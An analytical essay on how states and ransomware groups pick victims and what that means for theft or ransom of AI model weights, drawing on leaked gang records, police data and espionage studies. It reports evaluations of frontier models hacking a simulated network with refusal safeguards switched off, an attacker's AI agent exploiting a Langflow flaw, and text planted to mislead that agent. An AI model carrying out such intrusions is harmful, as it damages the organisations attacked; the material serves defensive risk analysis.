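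A state that reuses its tools can profit from a 5 percent chance at weights worth only $20 million to it, while a gang that starts from nothing needs an 80 percent chance. A developer that estimates the cost of an attack at $10 million and concludes that nobody would try may therefore be wrong about the state, even if it is right about the gang.

However, the marginal cost of an attack isn't zero. The best operators are scarce, and an agency that assigns them to an AI company takes them off other work. Each use of a secret flaw also risks revealing it, as in Schechter and Smith's calculation, and a flaw that opens many foreign networks may be worth more than one company's weights. This is probably part of why states save their best tools for a handful of targets.

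### How AI lowers the cost

Skilled labor has been a large part of the cost of a tailored attack, and AI models can now do some of that work. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

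In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168. Its best run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. No model had completed the AI Security Institute's easier network, which was small and weakly defended, until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

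The conditions favored the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, so the test didn't measure whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than intended, roughly as if someone had already broken in. And the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. However, the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

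$168 is the price of one stage of an attack under favorable conditions. A weight thief would still have to get into the developer's network, avoid the security team, copy out terabytes of data, and find servers to run the model. The thief would also need a model whose safeguards don't block the attack. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and, as Thesis9 reports, reserves the more permissive version for approved security users. Even so, $168 is low compared with the budgets of human attackers. An amateur with $1,000, the budget ceiling for OC1, could pay for five runs at the median price.

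The effect of cheaper attacks depends on the attacker. Suppose AI cut the attack's cost, C, from $10 million to almost nothing and left the expected penalty at $6 million. For the attacker who values the weights at $500 million, the break-even chance of success would fall from 3.2 to 1.2 percent, which matters little because the attack was probably worthwhile already. For one who values them at $20 million, it would fall from 80 to 30 percent, which could make a hopeless plan reasonable. For one who fears no punishment, it would fall almost to zero. Cheaper attacks therefore increase the danger most for developers whose weights have moderate value, and they make punishment a larger share of the remaining deterrence.

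AI models that can carry out attacks also weaken Herley's argument about finding victims. A tailored attack by an AI model still costs something for each target, so it isn't scalable in his sense, but the cost per target may be so low that the difference hardly matters. An attacker who gains $2 million from each profitable victim needs one attempt in 20 to succeed to break even if each attempt costs $100,000, but only one in 2,000 if it costs $1,000. If one target in 10,000 is profitable, the attacker at the higher cost has to find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. At the lower cost, a sign that is five times as common is enough. Small AI companies that relied on being hard to pick out would lose much of that protection, though turning stolen weights into money would be no easier.

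Lower costs took some time to lead to more attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The victims came from many sectors, so the rise is weak evidence about attacks on AI developers in particular.

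Defenders can use AI too, and a developer that finds its own flaws first reduces p even as its attackers' costs fall. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. But the attacks the agency has seen were easy to detect and exploited familiar weaknesses. Martin quotes the agency as saying that standard good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier.

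## How ransomware groups choose their victims

Ransomware groups are the criminals whose choice of victims is easiest to study. They negotiate in writing, they name some of their victims on public leak sites, and two of the largest have had their internal records leaked. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked Conti's internal chats. In May 2025, a hacker published the database behind LockBit's management panel. Both groups were after money, so their records can also be used to test how far costs and rewards explain what attackers do.

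### How the business works

Large ransomware groups resemble franchises. Operators write the software, run the leak site and handle payments. Affiliates break into companies, install the ransomware and negotiate. The two sides share the ransom. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) examined 32 Bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. In 17 cases, the recipients had immediately split the money by an exact percentage. Conti's share ranged from 5 to 40 percent and was most often 20 percent. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced 19 cases, and in 16 of them LockBit apparently kept 19 to 20 percent.

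Affiliates move freely between groups, partly in search of a better commission, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024). One victim in the LockBit chats was puzzled to be dealing with LockBit because RansomHub had attacked it. The affiliate had since joined LockBit and brought the victim's data along. A group's apparent preference for certain victims may therefore reflect the preferences of its current affiliates. Joining can also be cheap. LockBit's entry-level program cost $777, within RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur attempt. In the leaked database, 62 of the 75 accounts were labeled "newbie."

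To begin an attack, some affiliates break into the victim's network themselves, often with stolen passwords, and others buy access from brokers who specialize in break-ins. Once inside, the affiliate takes control of more machines, looks for backups to delete and copies out sensitive files. The ransomware then encrypts the files that remain. The affiliate leaves a note explaining how to make contact, and usually names a price in a private chat. If the victim doesn't pay, the group may publish the stolen files on its leak site. Security specialists call this double extortion, because the victim pays both to recover its files and to keep them private.

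*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a professional negotiator whose average case ended in a payment of $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 and $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. The paper points out that the break-ins had changed little, but attackers had become better at choosing whom to bargain with and how much to ask.

### Sizing up a victim from the inside

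Herley argued that finding profitable victims in advance is expensive, because few outward signs identify them. Ransomware groups can avoid this problem by breaking in first and reading the victim's financial records. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit affiliates who had read stolen contracts told several victims that their insurance would cover the ransom. Another affiliate cited a victim's bank statements. An affiliate who buys access from a broker also chooses among companies that someone has already broken into.

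Conti also researched companies using sources outside their networks. The news site Krebs on Security (2022) reported that in October 2021 a member urgently asked a manager for subscriptions to Crunchbase Pro and ZoomInfo, two business databases, to look up companies' earnings, insurance coverage and executive contacts. Varonis, a security company, describes a Conti team that worked with public sources, presumably to study victims. Such research could help a group pick targets, but it could equally help it decide how much ransom to demand from companies it had already entered.

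According to The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*, Conti almost exclusively attacked companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Dutch police records don't fit that description. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, collected 453 police reports from January 2019 to July 2022 and analyzed the 353 that described successful attacks on organizations. (Tom Meurs led several studies of overlapping Dutch cases, so their results don't independently confirm one another.) The victims of six kinds of ransomware looked like this:

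| Ransomware | Attacks | Median revenue of victims | Average opening demand | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCh0raix | 10 | €0.6 million | €750 | 20% |
| Phobos | 32 | €1.1 million | €21,190 | 30% |
| Sodinokibi | 32 | €3.6 million | €658,010 | 18.5% |
| Dharma | 14 | €4.0 million | €18,760 | 50% |
| LockBit | 16 | €4.6 million | €98,980 | 20% |
| Conti | 19 | €30.7 million | €6,598,380 | 16.7% |

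Conti's Dutch victims had a median revenue of about €31 million, far more than the typical victim of eCh0raix, which encrypts small storage devices and demands the same fixed sum from everyone. Besides the victim's revenue, the ransom apparently depends a great deal on which group attacks. Dharma and Sodinokibi hit companies of about the same median size, yet Sodinokibi's average demand was 35 times as high. These averages are easily skewed, however, because one enormous demand can multiply the average for a group with 20 or 30 victims.

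*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* tests more directly whether attackers treat rich victims differently. It covers 481 attacks recorded from 2019 to 2022 by the Dutch police or a company that helps victims recover. Some attackers state a fixed price and others invite the victim to negotiate. Negotiating takes time, so one would expect attackers to reserve it for victims who can pay a lot. Meurs and colleagues found that attackers were more likely to negotiate after stealing data, but found no evidence that they were more likely to do so when the victim had higher revenue. The researchers suggest that attackers may not know the revenue until the talks begin, which is hard to reconcile with the LockBit chats. Another possible explanation is that affiliates steal data mostly from larger victims. The statistical model includes data theft as a separate variable, so it could have attributed some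 or all of the effect of revenue to data theft.

Nationality can also rule a victim out. When LockBit affiliates found that one victim was a Russian organization and another spoke Russian, they referred both cases to the group's administrator, who offered free decryption and blamed an infiltrator for the attacks. The victims complained that the decryption tool didn't work. Sparing Russian victims probably gives the Russian police less reason to pursue the group, which would make punishment less likely.

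### What raises the ransom

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, modeled 382 attacks in two steps, because most victims pay nothing and the rest pay very different amounts. Backups and the use of an incident response company best explained whether a victim paid, while insurance, stolen data and revenue explained how much. Insured victims paid almost three times as much as uninsured ones. Victims whose data was stolen paid 4.4 or 5.5 times as much as those whose data wasn't (the paper gives both figures).

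Each 1 percent of extra revenue was associated with a ransom only 0.12 percent larger, so a company with ten times the revenue would pay about a third more, other things equal. Data theft therefore appears to affect the ransom much more than company size does. The attackers may explain some of that difference, since groups that steal data may be more skilled and may demand more from every victim.

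Opening demands in the police reports followed a similar pattern. They were higher when the attackers had stolen data or rented their ransomware from an operator, and when the victim had insurance. Meurs and colleagues list revenue and sector as significant in their results but only as possible influences in their discussion. More than half of the reports lacked the opening demand, so the team estimated the missing figures statistically. The average demand was highest, at €1.34 million, in information and communication technology, the sector that includes software companies. About 31 percent of victims in that sector paid, compared with 21 percent overall.

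Backups made the largest difference to payment. Only 6 percent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 28 percent of those with no backups and 48 percent of those whose backups became unusable in the attack. Backups protect less when attackers also steal data, because a backup can't stop publication. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reports that in the Dutch data, 40 percent of victims paid when attackers had taken data and 25 percent when they hadn't. The later study of negotiations found no separate effect of data theft on payment after accounting for the bargaining, so theft may lead to payment mainly by bringing the two sides into talks.

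The paradox in that study's title is that victims paid more often when the opening demand was high than when it was low and fixed. This happens because the cases least likely to end in payment have mostly dropped out by the time a victim decides, not because high prices make people more willing to pay. Attackers negotiate with selected victims, some of them never reply, and attackers offer discounts to only some of the rest.

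NCC Group's *We wait because we know you* goes further and concludes from more than 700 negotiations in 2019 and 2020 that attackers knew before the talks began what victims would end up paying. That can't be true of every group. In 237 transcripts from a public archive, Meurs and colleagues found that Akira, REvil and Conti got paid in 31 to 35 percent of their cases, but LockBit got paid in only 7 percent. LockBit also gave much smaller discounts than the other three, so it may have overestimated what its victims would pay.

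### Predicting the next victim

If groups have stable preferences, a company should be able to work out which of them is most likely to attack it. Massengale and Huff (2025) built a model to do this in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data*. They started with more than 10,000 publicly disclosed victims and kept the 409 for which they had good descriptions of the company and the group. They then used GPT-4 to extract profiles of the groups from about 229 threat reports.

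Because 409 cases were too few to train on, the researchers made about ten variations of each victim by slightly changing its revenue, its number of employees and the group's recent activity. They also needed examples of companies that the groups would not attack. No list of those exists, so they invented an equal number by altering the real victims, for example by moving one to a country where the group had no known victims. This produced 8,200 records. The model trained on four-fifths of them and classified 99 percent of the other 1,640 correctly, with 13 errors.

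We can learn little about real attacks from that score. Near copies of the same victim could appear in both the training and the test data, and the model had to distinguish real victims from non-victims that the researchers had created using their own rules. Those rules also affect the ranking of factors, which put the group's recent activity first, followed by the company's location, size, revenue and sector. The rules changed the activity figure with a probability of 95 percent, the country with 80 percent and the revenue with 70 percent, so the ranking may largely reflect those choices.

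One of Massengale and Huff's examples is an American car-industry manufacturer with 5,000 employees and revenue of $2.1 billion. The model rated its risk from the group behind Phobos as extremely high. In the Dutch police data, half of the Phobos victims had revenue below about €1.1 million, although a few were very large. Massengale and Huff acknowledge that their data overrepresent American companies, and they want to replace the synthetic records with real ones. Until they do, their most believable finding is that an inactive group is unlikely to attack anyone.

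### The victims who never appear

Many lists of ransomware victims come from the groups' leak sites, which may be incomplete. Groups use these sites to punish victims that refuse to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. Groups may also prefer to name famous victims to build their reputation, and some lack the resources to publish every case.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists of Dutch victims from 2019 to 2022, taken from the police, an incident response company and leak sites, to estimate how many attacks are missing from them. It uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. The less the lists overlap, the more victims are probably missing from all of them. The paper estimates that attackers hit companies with more than 250 employees 138 times. The three lists together contained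 57 of those attacks, and the leak sites only 19, or about one in seven of the estimated total.

Groups also exaggerate, so counts of the thefts they claim include some that never happened. Meurs and colleagues observed in 2022 that many groups claimed to have stolen data but most had not. In one negotiation, Akira told the victim that it was preparing a list of the stolen data, then admitted that it had taken none.

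Even with better data, it is hard to tell whether attackers deliberately choose large companies. The estimated yearly risk was 1.3 percent for companies with more than 250 employees and 0.6 percent for those with 51 to 250. The team judged its estimate for smaller companies unreliable. A national survey of Dutch businesses gave figures of 4 percent for large companies in 2021 and 0.3 percent for the self-employed. Attackers may prefer large companies because they can pay more. But a large company also has more passwords to steal and more machines to keep updated, so it would suffer more attacks even if attackers picked networks at random.

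### Ransomware built for model files

Ransomware called ENCFORGE, which appeared in July 2026, was clearly designed to target AI companies. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), an analysis for the security company Sysdig, reports that the program encrypts about 180 file types, including the main formats for model weights, training data and the databases that AI applications search. The program's help text suggests also encrypting the small files that developers produce when they adapt a model to a special task.

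The attacker, whom Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, left much of the work to an AI agent. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The US government had listed the flaw as being exploited since May 2025. When the agent failed to download ENCFORGE, it wrote and corrected a series of scripts, and within five and a half minutes it had a way to run the program on the underlying machine.

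ENCFORGE is built to encrypt model files, not steal them. Clark found no code in it for sending data anywhere, saw no data leave the network during the attack, and found no leak site, so the attacker's only leverage was the encryption. Clark doesn't name a victim or report whether the encryption succeeded. He mentions that someone had planted text for the agent in the earlier attack, which suggests that the target was a decoy. ENCFORGE is good evidence that at least one extortionist considers model files worth encrypting for ransom, but it isn't evidence that anyone has paid to get them back.

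Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a typical company's adapted model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a high figure. The estimate also assumes that the victim has no current backup. Weights are easier to back up than most business data because a finished model, unlike a database of orders, doesn't change, so a single offline copy is a complete backup. A developer in the middle of a training run could still lose the work done since its last saved copy. The most exposed company is probably a small one that keeps its only adapted model and the training data on the same server.

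### What an AI developer offers an extortionist

The Dutch studies don't separate AI developers from other technology companies, so applying them to AI developers requires some extrapolation. The largest developers could afford very large ransoms, but revenue had a weak effect on payments in the studies, and a group would first have to breach the developer's network. A mid-sized developer may be a more practical victim. If it has just announced a large funding round, an extortionist can look up the amount on Crunchbase and estimate what the developer could pay.

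Downtime does the most harm to a developer that runs its model for paying customers, because its own income and its customers' products both stop, while a laboratory that only does research loses working time. Sensitive data could matter more than revenue or downtime. A developer may hold users' private conversations with its chatbot, documents uploaded by business customers, and unpublished research. A small company with a medical or legal model could hold more damaging secrets than a larger company whose model writes advertisements.

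A group could also steal the weights and threaten to publish them. The threat would not work against the developer of an open-weight model, but other developers might pay a great deal to keep their weights private. If publication would cost the developer L, and paying lowers the chance of publication from a to b, the most it should pay is (a − b) × L. For example, if publication would cost $100 million and paying would lower the chance from 90 to 40 percent, the developer should pay at most $50 million. If it thinks the group would keep a copy and sell it anyway, so that the chance falls only to 80 percent, it should pay at most $10 million.

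Extortionists have some reason to keep their promises, because future victims won't pay a group known to cheat. Of the 119 paying victims in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, at least nine faced further demands, but none of those demands came from a failure to delete stolen data. Extortionists would be more tempted to break a promise to delete model weights than one to delete customer records, because another buyer might want the weights.

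Taking the weights also puts the rest of the attack at risk. Contracts and customer records may fit in a few gigabytes, while copying a frontier model unnoticed could take weeks. If the extra copying adds a 20 percent chance that defenders notice and the group loses everything, the ransom it expects if the theft succeeds must be 25 percent higher for the group to break even (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If the added chance is 50 percent, that ransom must double. Many groups would probably take only the documents.

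A thief can copy a small model in minutes with little added risk. Ransomware affiliates often decide what a victim is worth only after they get in, so some could steal such a model's weights without having set out to attack an AI company. The number of ransomware groups that try to enter a developer's network may therefore depend more on its exposed software and stolen passwords than on how good its model is.

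## How states choose whom to spy on

A state is more likely than a ransomware group to decide what it wants first and then look for whoever has it. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German maker of optics and electronics, asked the Stasi, the country's security ministry, for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. By September 1988, informants codenamed Zelter and Joker had delivered a chip and technology for making it. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the case in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* and note that other East German companies apparently sent the Stasi similar wish lists.

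Because the ministry carried out the theft for the company, it didn't have to find a buyer. A state that steals model weights for its own use also avoids the resale problem that deters criminals. The value of the stolen weights, V in the attacker's calculation, then depends on the government's goals, and the weights may have no market price.

### Goals, patience and punishment

Governments hack for different reasons. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, compiles politically relevant cyber operations from public reports. In its data, over 69 percent of operations by Russian actors included some form of disruption, up from 55 percent (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, 2026). Chinese actors concentrated on espionage and on gaining access that they didn't immediately use. North Korea also steals for money. EuRepoC's *Q4 Briefing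 2025* (2026) reports that Moonstone Sleet, a group linked to the North Korean government, is suspected of having worked as an affiliate of the ransomware operator Qilin.

A large budget makes a state persistent as well as powerful. The political scientist William Akoto argues that states hack steadily only after they have paid the high fixed cost of building a capable organization, according to American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026). An agency that has already paid that cost can pursue a target that will take years to yield any benefit.

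A state can also approach its goal in stages. Griffith mentions hackers who attacked adhesive companies in the hope of eventually taking over the production of stamps. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the adhesive company might be a small software supplier whose managers see no reason a foreign government would care about them.

Prosecution rarely reaches the people who choose the targets. In July 2025, police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that knocks websites offline. They arrested two people and obtained seven arrest warrants, but the group was active again within a week. The United States and its partners later concluded that an organization established for the Kremlin had created the group, and that the organization's employees helped select targets. According to Griffith, the 2018 American indictment of two suspected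 members of the Chinese group APT10 also produced no results.

The people a state recruits inside a company face a much greater risk. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes the case of David Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, who downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job with a competitor in Shanghai. The authorities arrested Lee before the secrets left the country. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, an individual who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can get 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. These penalties may well deter an engineer, but not the official trying to recruit one.

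### Public counts of state attacks

EuRepoC lists 179 operations against targets in the European Union in 2025 and 480 against targets elsewhere. Only 34 operations are attributed to China, and four of those targeted EU members. Rottinger and colleagues think China may be showing restraint toward the EU, but they also believe the data miss much of China's activity. North Korea's Lazarus hit targets in 31 countries and the Chinese groups APT27 and APT31 each hit targets in 13, while the Russian groups active in the EU averaged fewer than three.

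The sector figures are less informative about states. EuRepoC recorded 87 incidents at critical infrastructure in the EU in 2025, including 18 in transport and 15 in health. The share that hit digital providers rose by 9.5 percentage points, but most of those attacks had no known attacker or came from criminals. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data covers incidents between pairs of rival states, so it is better suited to studying how rivals treat each other than to predicting which companies they will target.

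CERT-EU, which defends the EU's institutions, identified at least 174 hostile groups active against those institutions or the organizations around them in 2025. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* puts espionage and prepositioning (gaining access for later use) at 38 percent of recorded activity and cybercrime at 30 percent. The mix would probably be different for an AI developer, since EU institutions hold diplomatic secrets and most companies don't. In *Cyber menu 2025*, Estonia's cybersecurity authority, RIA, describes extensive cooperation between the Chinese state and private hacking companies, which makes it harder to tell a government's priorities from a contractor's.

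The figure that comes closest to covering AI companies is secondhand. *China-Linked Threat Groups Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the security company CrowdStrike attributes over 58 percent of state-sponsored attacks on the technology sector to groups linked to China. Five of these groups reportedly seek AI training data, machine-learning systems and proprietary research. The percentage describes who attacks technology companies, not how many of the attackers want AI models, so it doesn't support the briefing's headline, which claims that 58 percent of the attacks targeted AI infrastructure. Tech Jacks Solutions also acknowledges that it has no independent verification.

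### Leading firms in strategic industries

Kao and Tadepalli provide better evidence on which companies attract spies. They compiled 164 attempts to steal American companies' proprietary information, using court records, Justice Department announcements, news reports and earlier lists, including one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. They left out breaches that exposed only customer data. China was the beneficiary in 129 cases, or 79 percent, and 126 of the attempts succeeded.

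Semiconductors were the most frequent target, and plastics, pharmaceuticals and aircraft also appeared repeatedly. Among the targeted industries, 88 percent make products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 percent of industries in general. In over half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry. This pattern disappeared when Kao and Tadepalli used broader industry categories, which suggests that spies look for the leader in a specialty rather than the biggest company in a wide field. If that holds for AI, the best developer of protein-design models could attract a state even though it is far smaller than OpenAI.

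Some spies seek business information rather than technology. An operations manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

Kao and Tadepalli stress that the cases are a selective sample, because they include only thefts that somebody detected and reported. Prosecutors' priorities also changed. People of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2008 and 52 percent from 2009 to 2015. Some of that increase may reflect where investigators looked. Market leaders may appear so often partly because they have the staff to notice a theft and the lawyers to pursue it.

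Victims' revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years of a successful theft, relative to other companies in the same industry. Their research spending fell by a similar amount, though that estimate is less precise. Companies that spies tried and failed to rob showed no such decline, which makes it less likely that the spies had picked companies already headed for trouble. But the comparison doesn't rule out that badly run companies both lose secrets more easily and do worse afterward.

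A victim's loss is a poor measure of what the thief gained. American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40 percent over ten years, yet Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained export share as a result. Export figures don't capture military uses or sales inside China, so the thefts may still have been worthwhile for the Chinese government.

### Whether spying follows industrial plans

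The idea that governments steal to build up chosen industries is older than the rivalry with China. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act partly because of suspicions that France was using espionage to develop a computer industry. There is circumstantial evidence that China steals for the same purpose. Semiconductors, aircraft and pharmaceuticals, three of the most frequent targets in Kao and Tadepalli's data, are also among the priorities of Made in China 2025, China's 2015 industrial plan.

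That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plan covers most advanced manufacturing and almost any theft of valuable technology would match it. Many of the cases also happened before the plan appeared in 2015. A convincing test would check whether thefts then rose more in the listed industries than in equally advanced ones that the plan left out. Kao and Tadepalli don't run this test. Their finding about military uses also suggests another explanation, since the plan's industries matter to the armed forces too.

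*Who spies on whom?* (Akoto, 2024) reports that economic espionage is most common between countries with similar products and manufacturing, rather than by poor countries against rich ones that make quite different things. This may be because a thief needs factories and engineers who can use the stolen information. If so, a state with its own AI industry would be more likely to steal model weights than one without.

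The Stasi's files give the clearest evidence of a link between planning and theft, because they record what the spies collected whether or not the victims noticed. Informants delivered 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used Stasi staff's keywords to assign 151,627 of them to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of those, 100,279, concerned office machines, computers and electronics, followed by chemicals with 33,409. In the 1970s, East Germany's leaders decided to make the country a world leader in computing, and the Stasi concentrated on companies such as IBM and Siemens.

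Trade policy can also influence what states steal. East Germany relied more on espionage as the Western embargo tightened. *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (Akoto, 2025) argues that cutting trade with China may encourage state hacking today. Restrictions on AI chips could either encourage or discourage the theft of models, because a country short of computing power, as Russia is, has more reason to want foreign models but less ability to run them.

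### A test of routine activity theory

Griffith's master's thesis at Michigan State University addresses part of the question of whether the criminologists' account of suitable targets still works when the attacker is a state. It uses the Extremist Cyber Crime Database, which covers 588 targets of ideologically motivated attacks in the United States from 1998 to 2018. Attacks on 211 of the targets were proven or believed to be state-sponsored, attacks on 188 were not, and there was too little information to classify the other 189.

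Griffith used logistic regression to predict whether an attack had a state sponsor. The thesis used the type of target as a proxy for value. Its proxy for inertia was whether an attack was isolated, linked to others or part of a chronic series, and its proxy for visibility and access was whether the attack used a software flaw. It did not measure guardianship.

Griffith expected states to prefer government and military targets, but government targets were no more likely than businesses to have faced a state-sponsored attack. The odds of state sponsorship were 3.4 times as high for individuals as for businesses, and 2.5 times as high for organizations outside business and government. Software flaws made no clear difference. That result means little, because only 12 targets had a recorded zero-day and Griffith counted missing information as no flaw. Chronic attacks had about 84 percent lower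 odds of state sponsorship than isolated ones, which was also the reverse of the prediction. (One passage of the thesis describes them as more likely to be state-sponsored, but the coefficient is negative.)

Griffith then added other variables and compared the models by pseudo R², a measure of fit on which a higher number means better predictions:

| Variables in the model | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|
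| Target suitability only | 0.094 |
| Target type and repetition, plus the attacker's technical skill | 0.152 |
| Target type and repetition, plus the method of attack | 0.253 |
| Target type and repetition, plus motive | 0.340 |
| Target type and repetition, plus group membership | 0.423 |
| Skill, method, motive and group membership, without any target variables | 0.607 |

The best model contains nothing about the target, so the jump from 0.094 to 0.607 means that the attacker's characteristics and methods identify state sponsorship much better than the victim's do. This is unsurprising, because investigators use skill, organization and methods to decide whether a state was involved in the first place. The jump doesn't show that target suitability predicts state sponsorship well once a researcher controls for other factors.

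The scores aren't strictly comparable either, because information was missing for different targets in different models. Group membership, for example, was unknown for 256 of the 588 targets. The estimate for financially motivated attacks is based on eight targets and is so extreme that probably none of them had a state sponsor. This improves the fit but gives little information about other attacks.

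More importantly, the database, like the archive of website defacements, leaves out the targets that attackers passed over, so the thesis can't show why a state chose one organization over another. The attackers also had ideological aims, which they often pursued by taking websites offline, defacing them or publishing personal details. Griffith's results are a reason to doubt that crude target categories can distinguish states from other attackers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether value and access affect which AI company a spy agency chooses.

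### What East Germany gained

Most estimates of the value of espionage start from the victims' losses. Glitz and Meyersson could measure the thief's gain because they had both the Stasi's records and comparable economic data for the two Germanys. They used total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. For each of the 16 sectors, they tested whether East Germany's productivity gap with the West narrowed in the three years after the sector received more stolen information relative to its output. They controlled for patents, the size of the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors, and differences between years.

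East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany did narrow, but the Stasi may have sent more spies to sectors that East Germany already expected to improve. Glitz and Meyersson therefore estimated the effect of information lost through the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. This estimate was more than twice as large as the one in their main analysis. They also found no comparable gain against West Germany in 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the stolen information.

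Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The benefit was substantial, but East Germany remained far behind. Even in electronics, the Stasi's favorite sector, the gap widened between 1972 and 1989. In the earlier 2017 version of their study, they estimate that it would have widened much more without the stolen information.

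Most of the gain came from a small part of the material. Of the items whose quality the Stasi assessed, it rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable," and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. In *Out of Sight*, the historian Jonathan Zatlin is more skeptical of the Stasi's reputation and describes how it wasted considerable time and resources in the case of one of its most capable spies. Both accounts can be true if the gains from a few excellent thefts outweighed a great deal of wasted work.

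Stolen information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers could use it. But it discouraged original research, and sectors that received more of it later applied for fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called stealing information "a way to keep up" but not to become a world leader.

The spying looks very cheap for what it gained. The 2017 version puts the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988. The foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget was about 17.5 million Deutsche Marks, with its East German portion converted at the unofficial exchange rate. The ratio is more than 400 to 1, but it shouldn't be taken literally, because it compares one year's budget with the benefits of nearly two decades of theft, and the budget may leave out salaries. Glitz and Meyersson also warn that the cost figures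 are unreliable. Still, the program would have paid for itself even if the true return were a small fraction of that.

### Why the counts are too low

Data on modern espionage include only the thefts that somebody noticed and made public. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* counts around 40 reported state-sponsored espionage operations between 2014 and 2016 and hundreds since, and argues that the true scale is probably higher. The increase may reflect better detection as well as more spying. Experts RAND interviewed for its study of model weights said most top-level state attacks never become public.

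Disclosure can also take years. The Czech government, the EU and NATO responded publicly in May 2025 to a breach of the Czech foreign ministry that dated from 2022.

Researchers' counting methods make Chinese operations look rarer than they are. When hackers use one software flaw against thousands of organizations, EuRepoC may record a single operation against a few broad sectors, because the public reports don't name the victims. Rottinger and colleagues also describe signs that Chinese state groups have begun to use ransomware, possibly as a smokescreen. In 2025, the Warlock ransomware group, APT27 and APT31 all exploited two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the flaws were made public. An AI company that finds its files encrypted could therefore be wrong to assume that the attacker wanted only a ransom.

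Uneven detection can reverse a ranking of states by how many operations they carry out. Suppose one state carries out 100 quiet thefts and 10 percent become public, while another carries out 50 disruptive attacks and 80 percent become public. A database of public incidents would show 10 operations by the first state and 40 by the second, even though the first carried out twice as many.

Estimates of the total damage are no more reliable. Glitz and Meyersson cite figures of about $19 billion a year for the United States and €11.8 billion for Germany, both from the low end of the available range. The German labor research institute IAB (2025) cites about $400 billion for the United States and €200 billion for Germany, for espionage in a broad sense. The years and definitions differ, but a roughly twentyfold gap gives a developer little basis for planning.

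A developer should therefore be only slightly reassured if no state is publicly known to have stolen its weights. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already copied them, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower its estimate only to about 26 percent (0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)).

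## What stolen weights are worth, and to whom

Whether a state or a gang tries to steal a model depends on what it could do with the copy. In the payoff calculation, V was an assumed number, $20 million in one case and $500 million in another. Stolen frontier weights have no public price, so the practical way to estimate V is to go through their uses. For each use, the thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best model it could get some other way. A model that was expensive to train may therefore be worth little to someone who can download one nearly as good.

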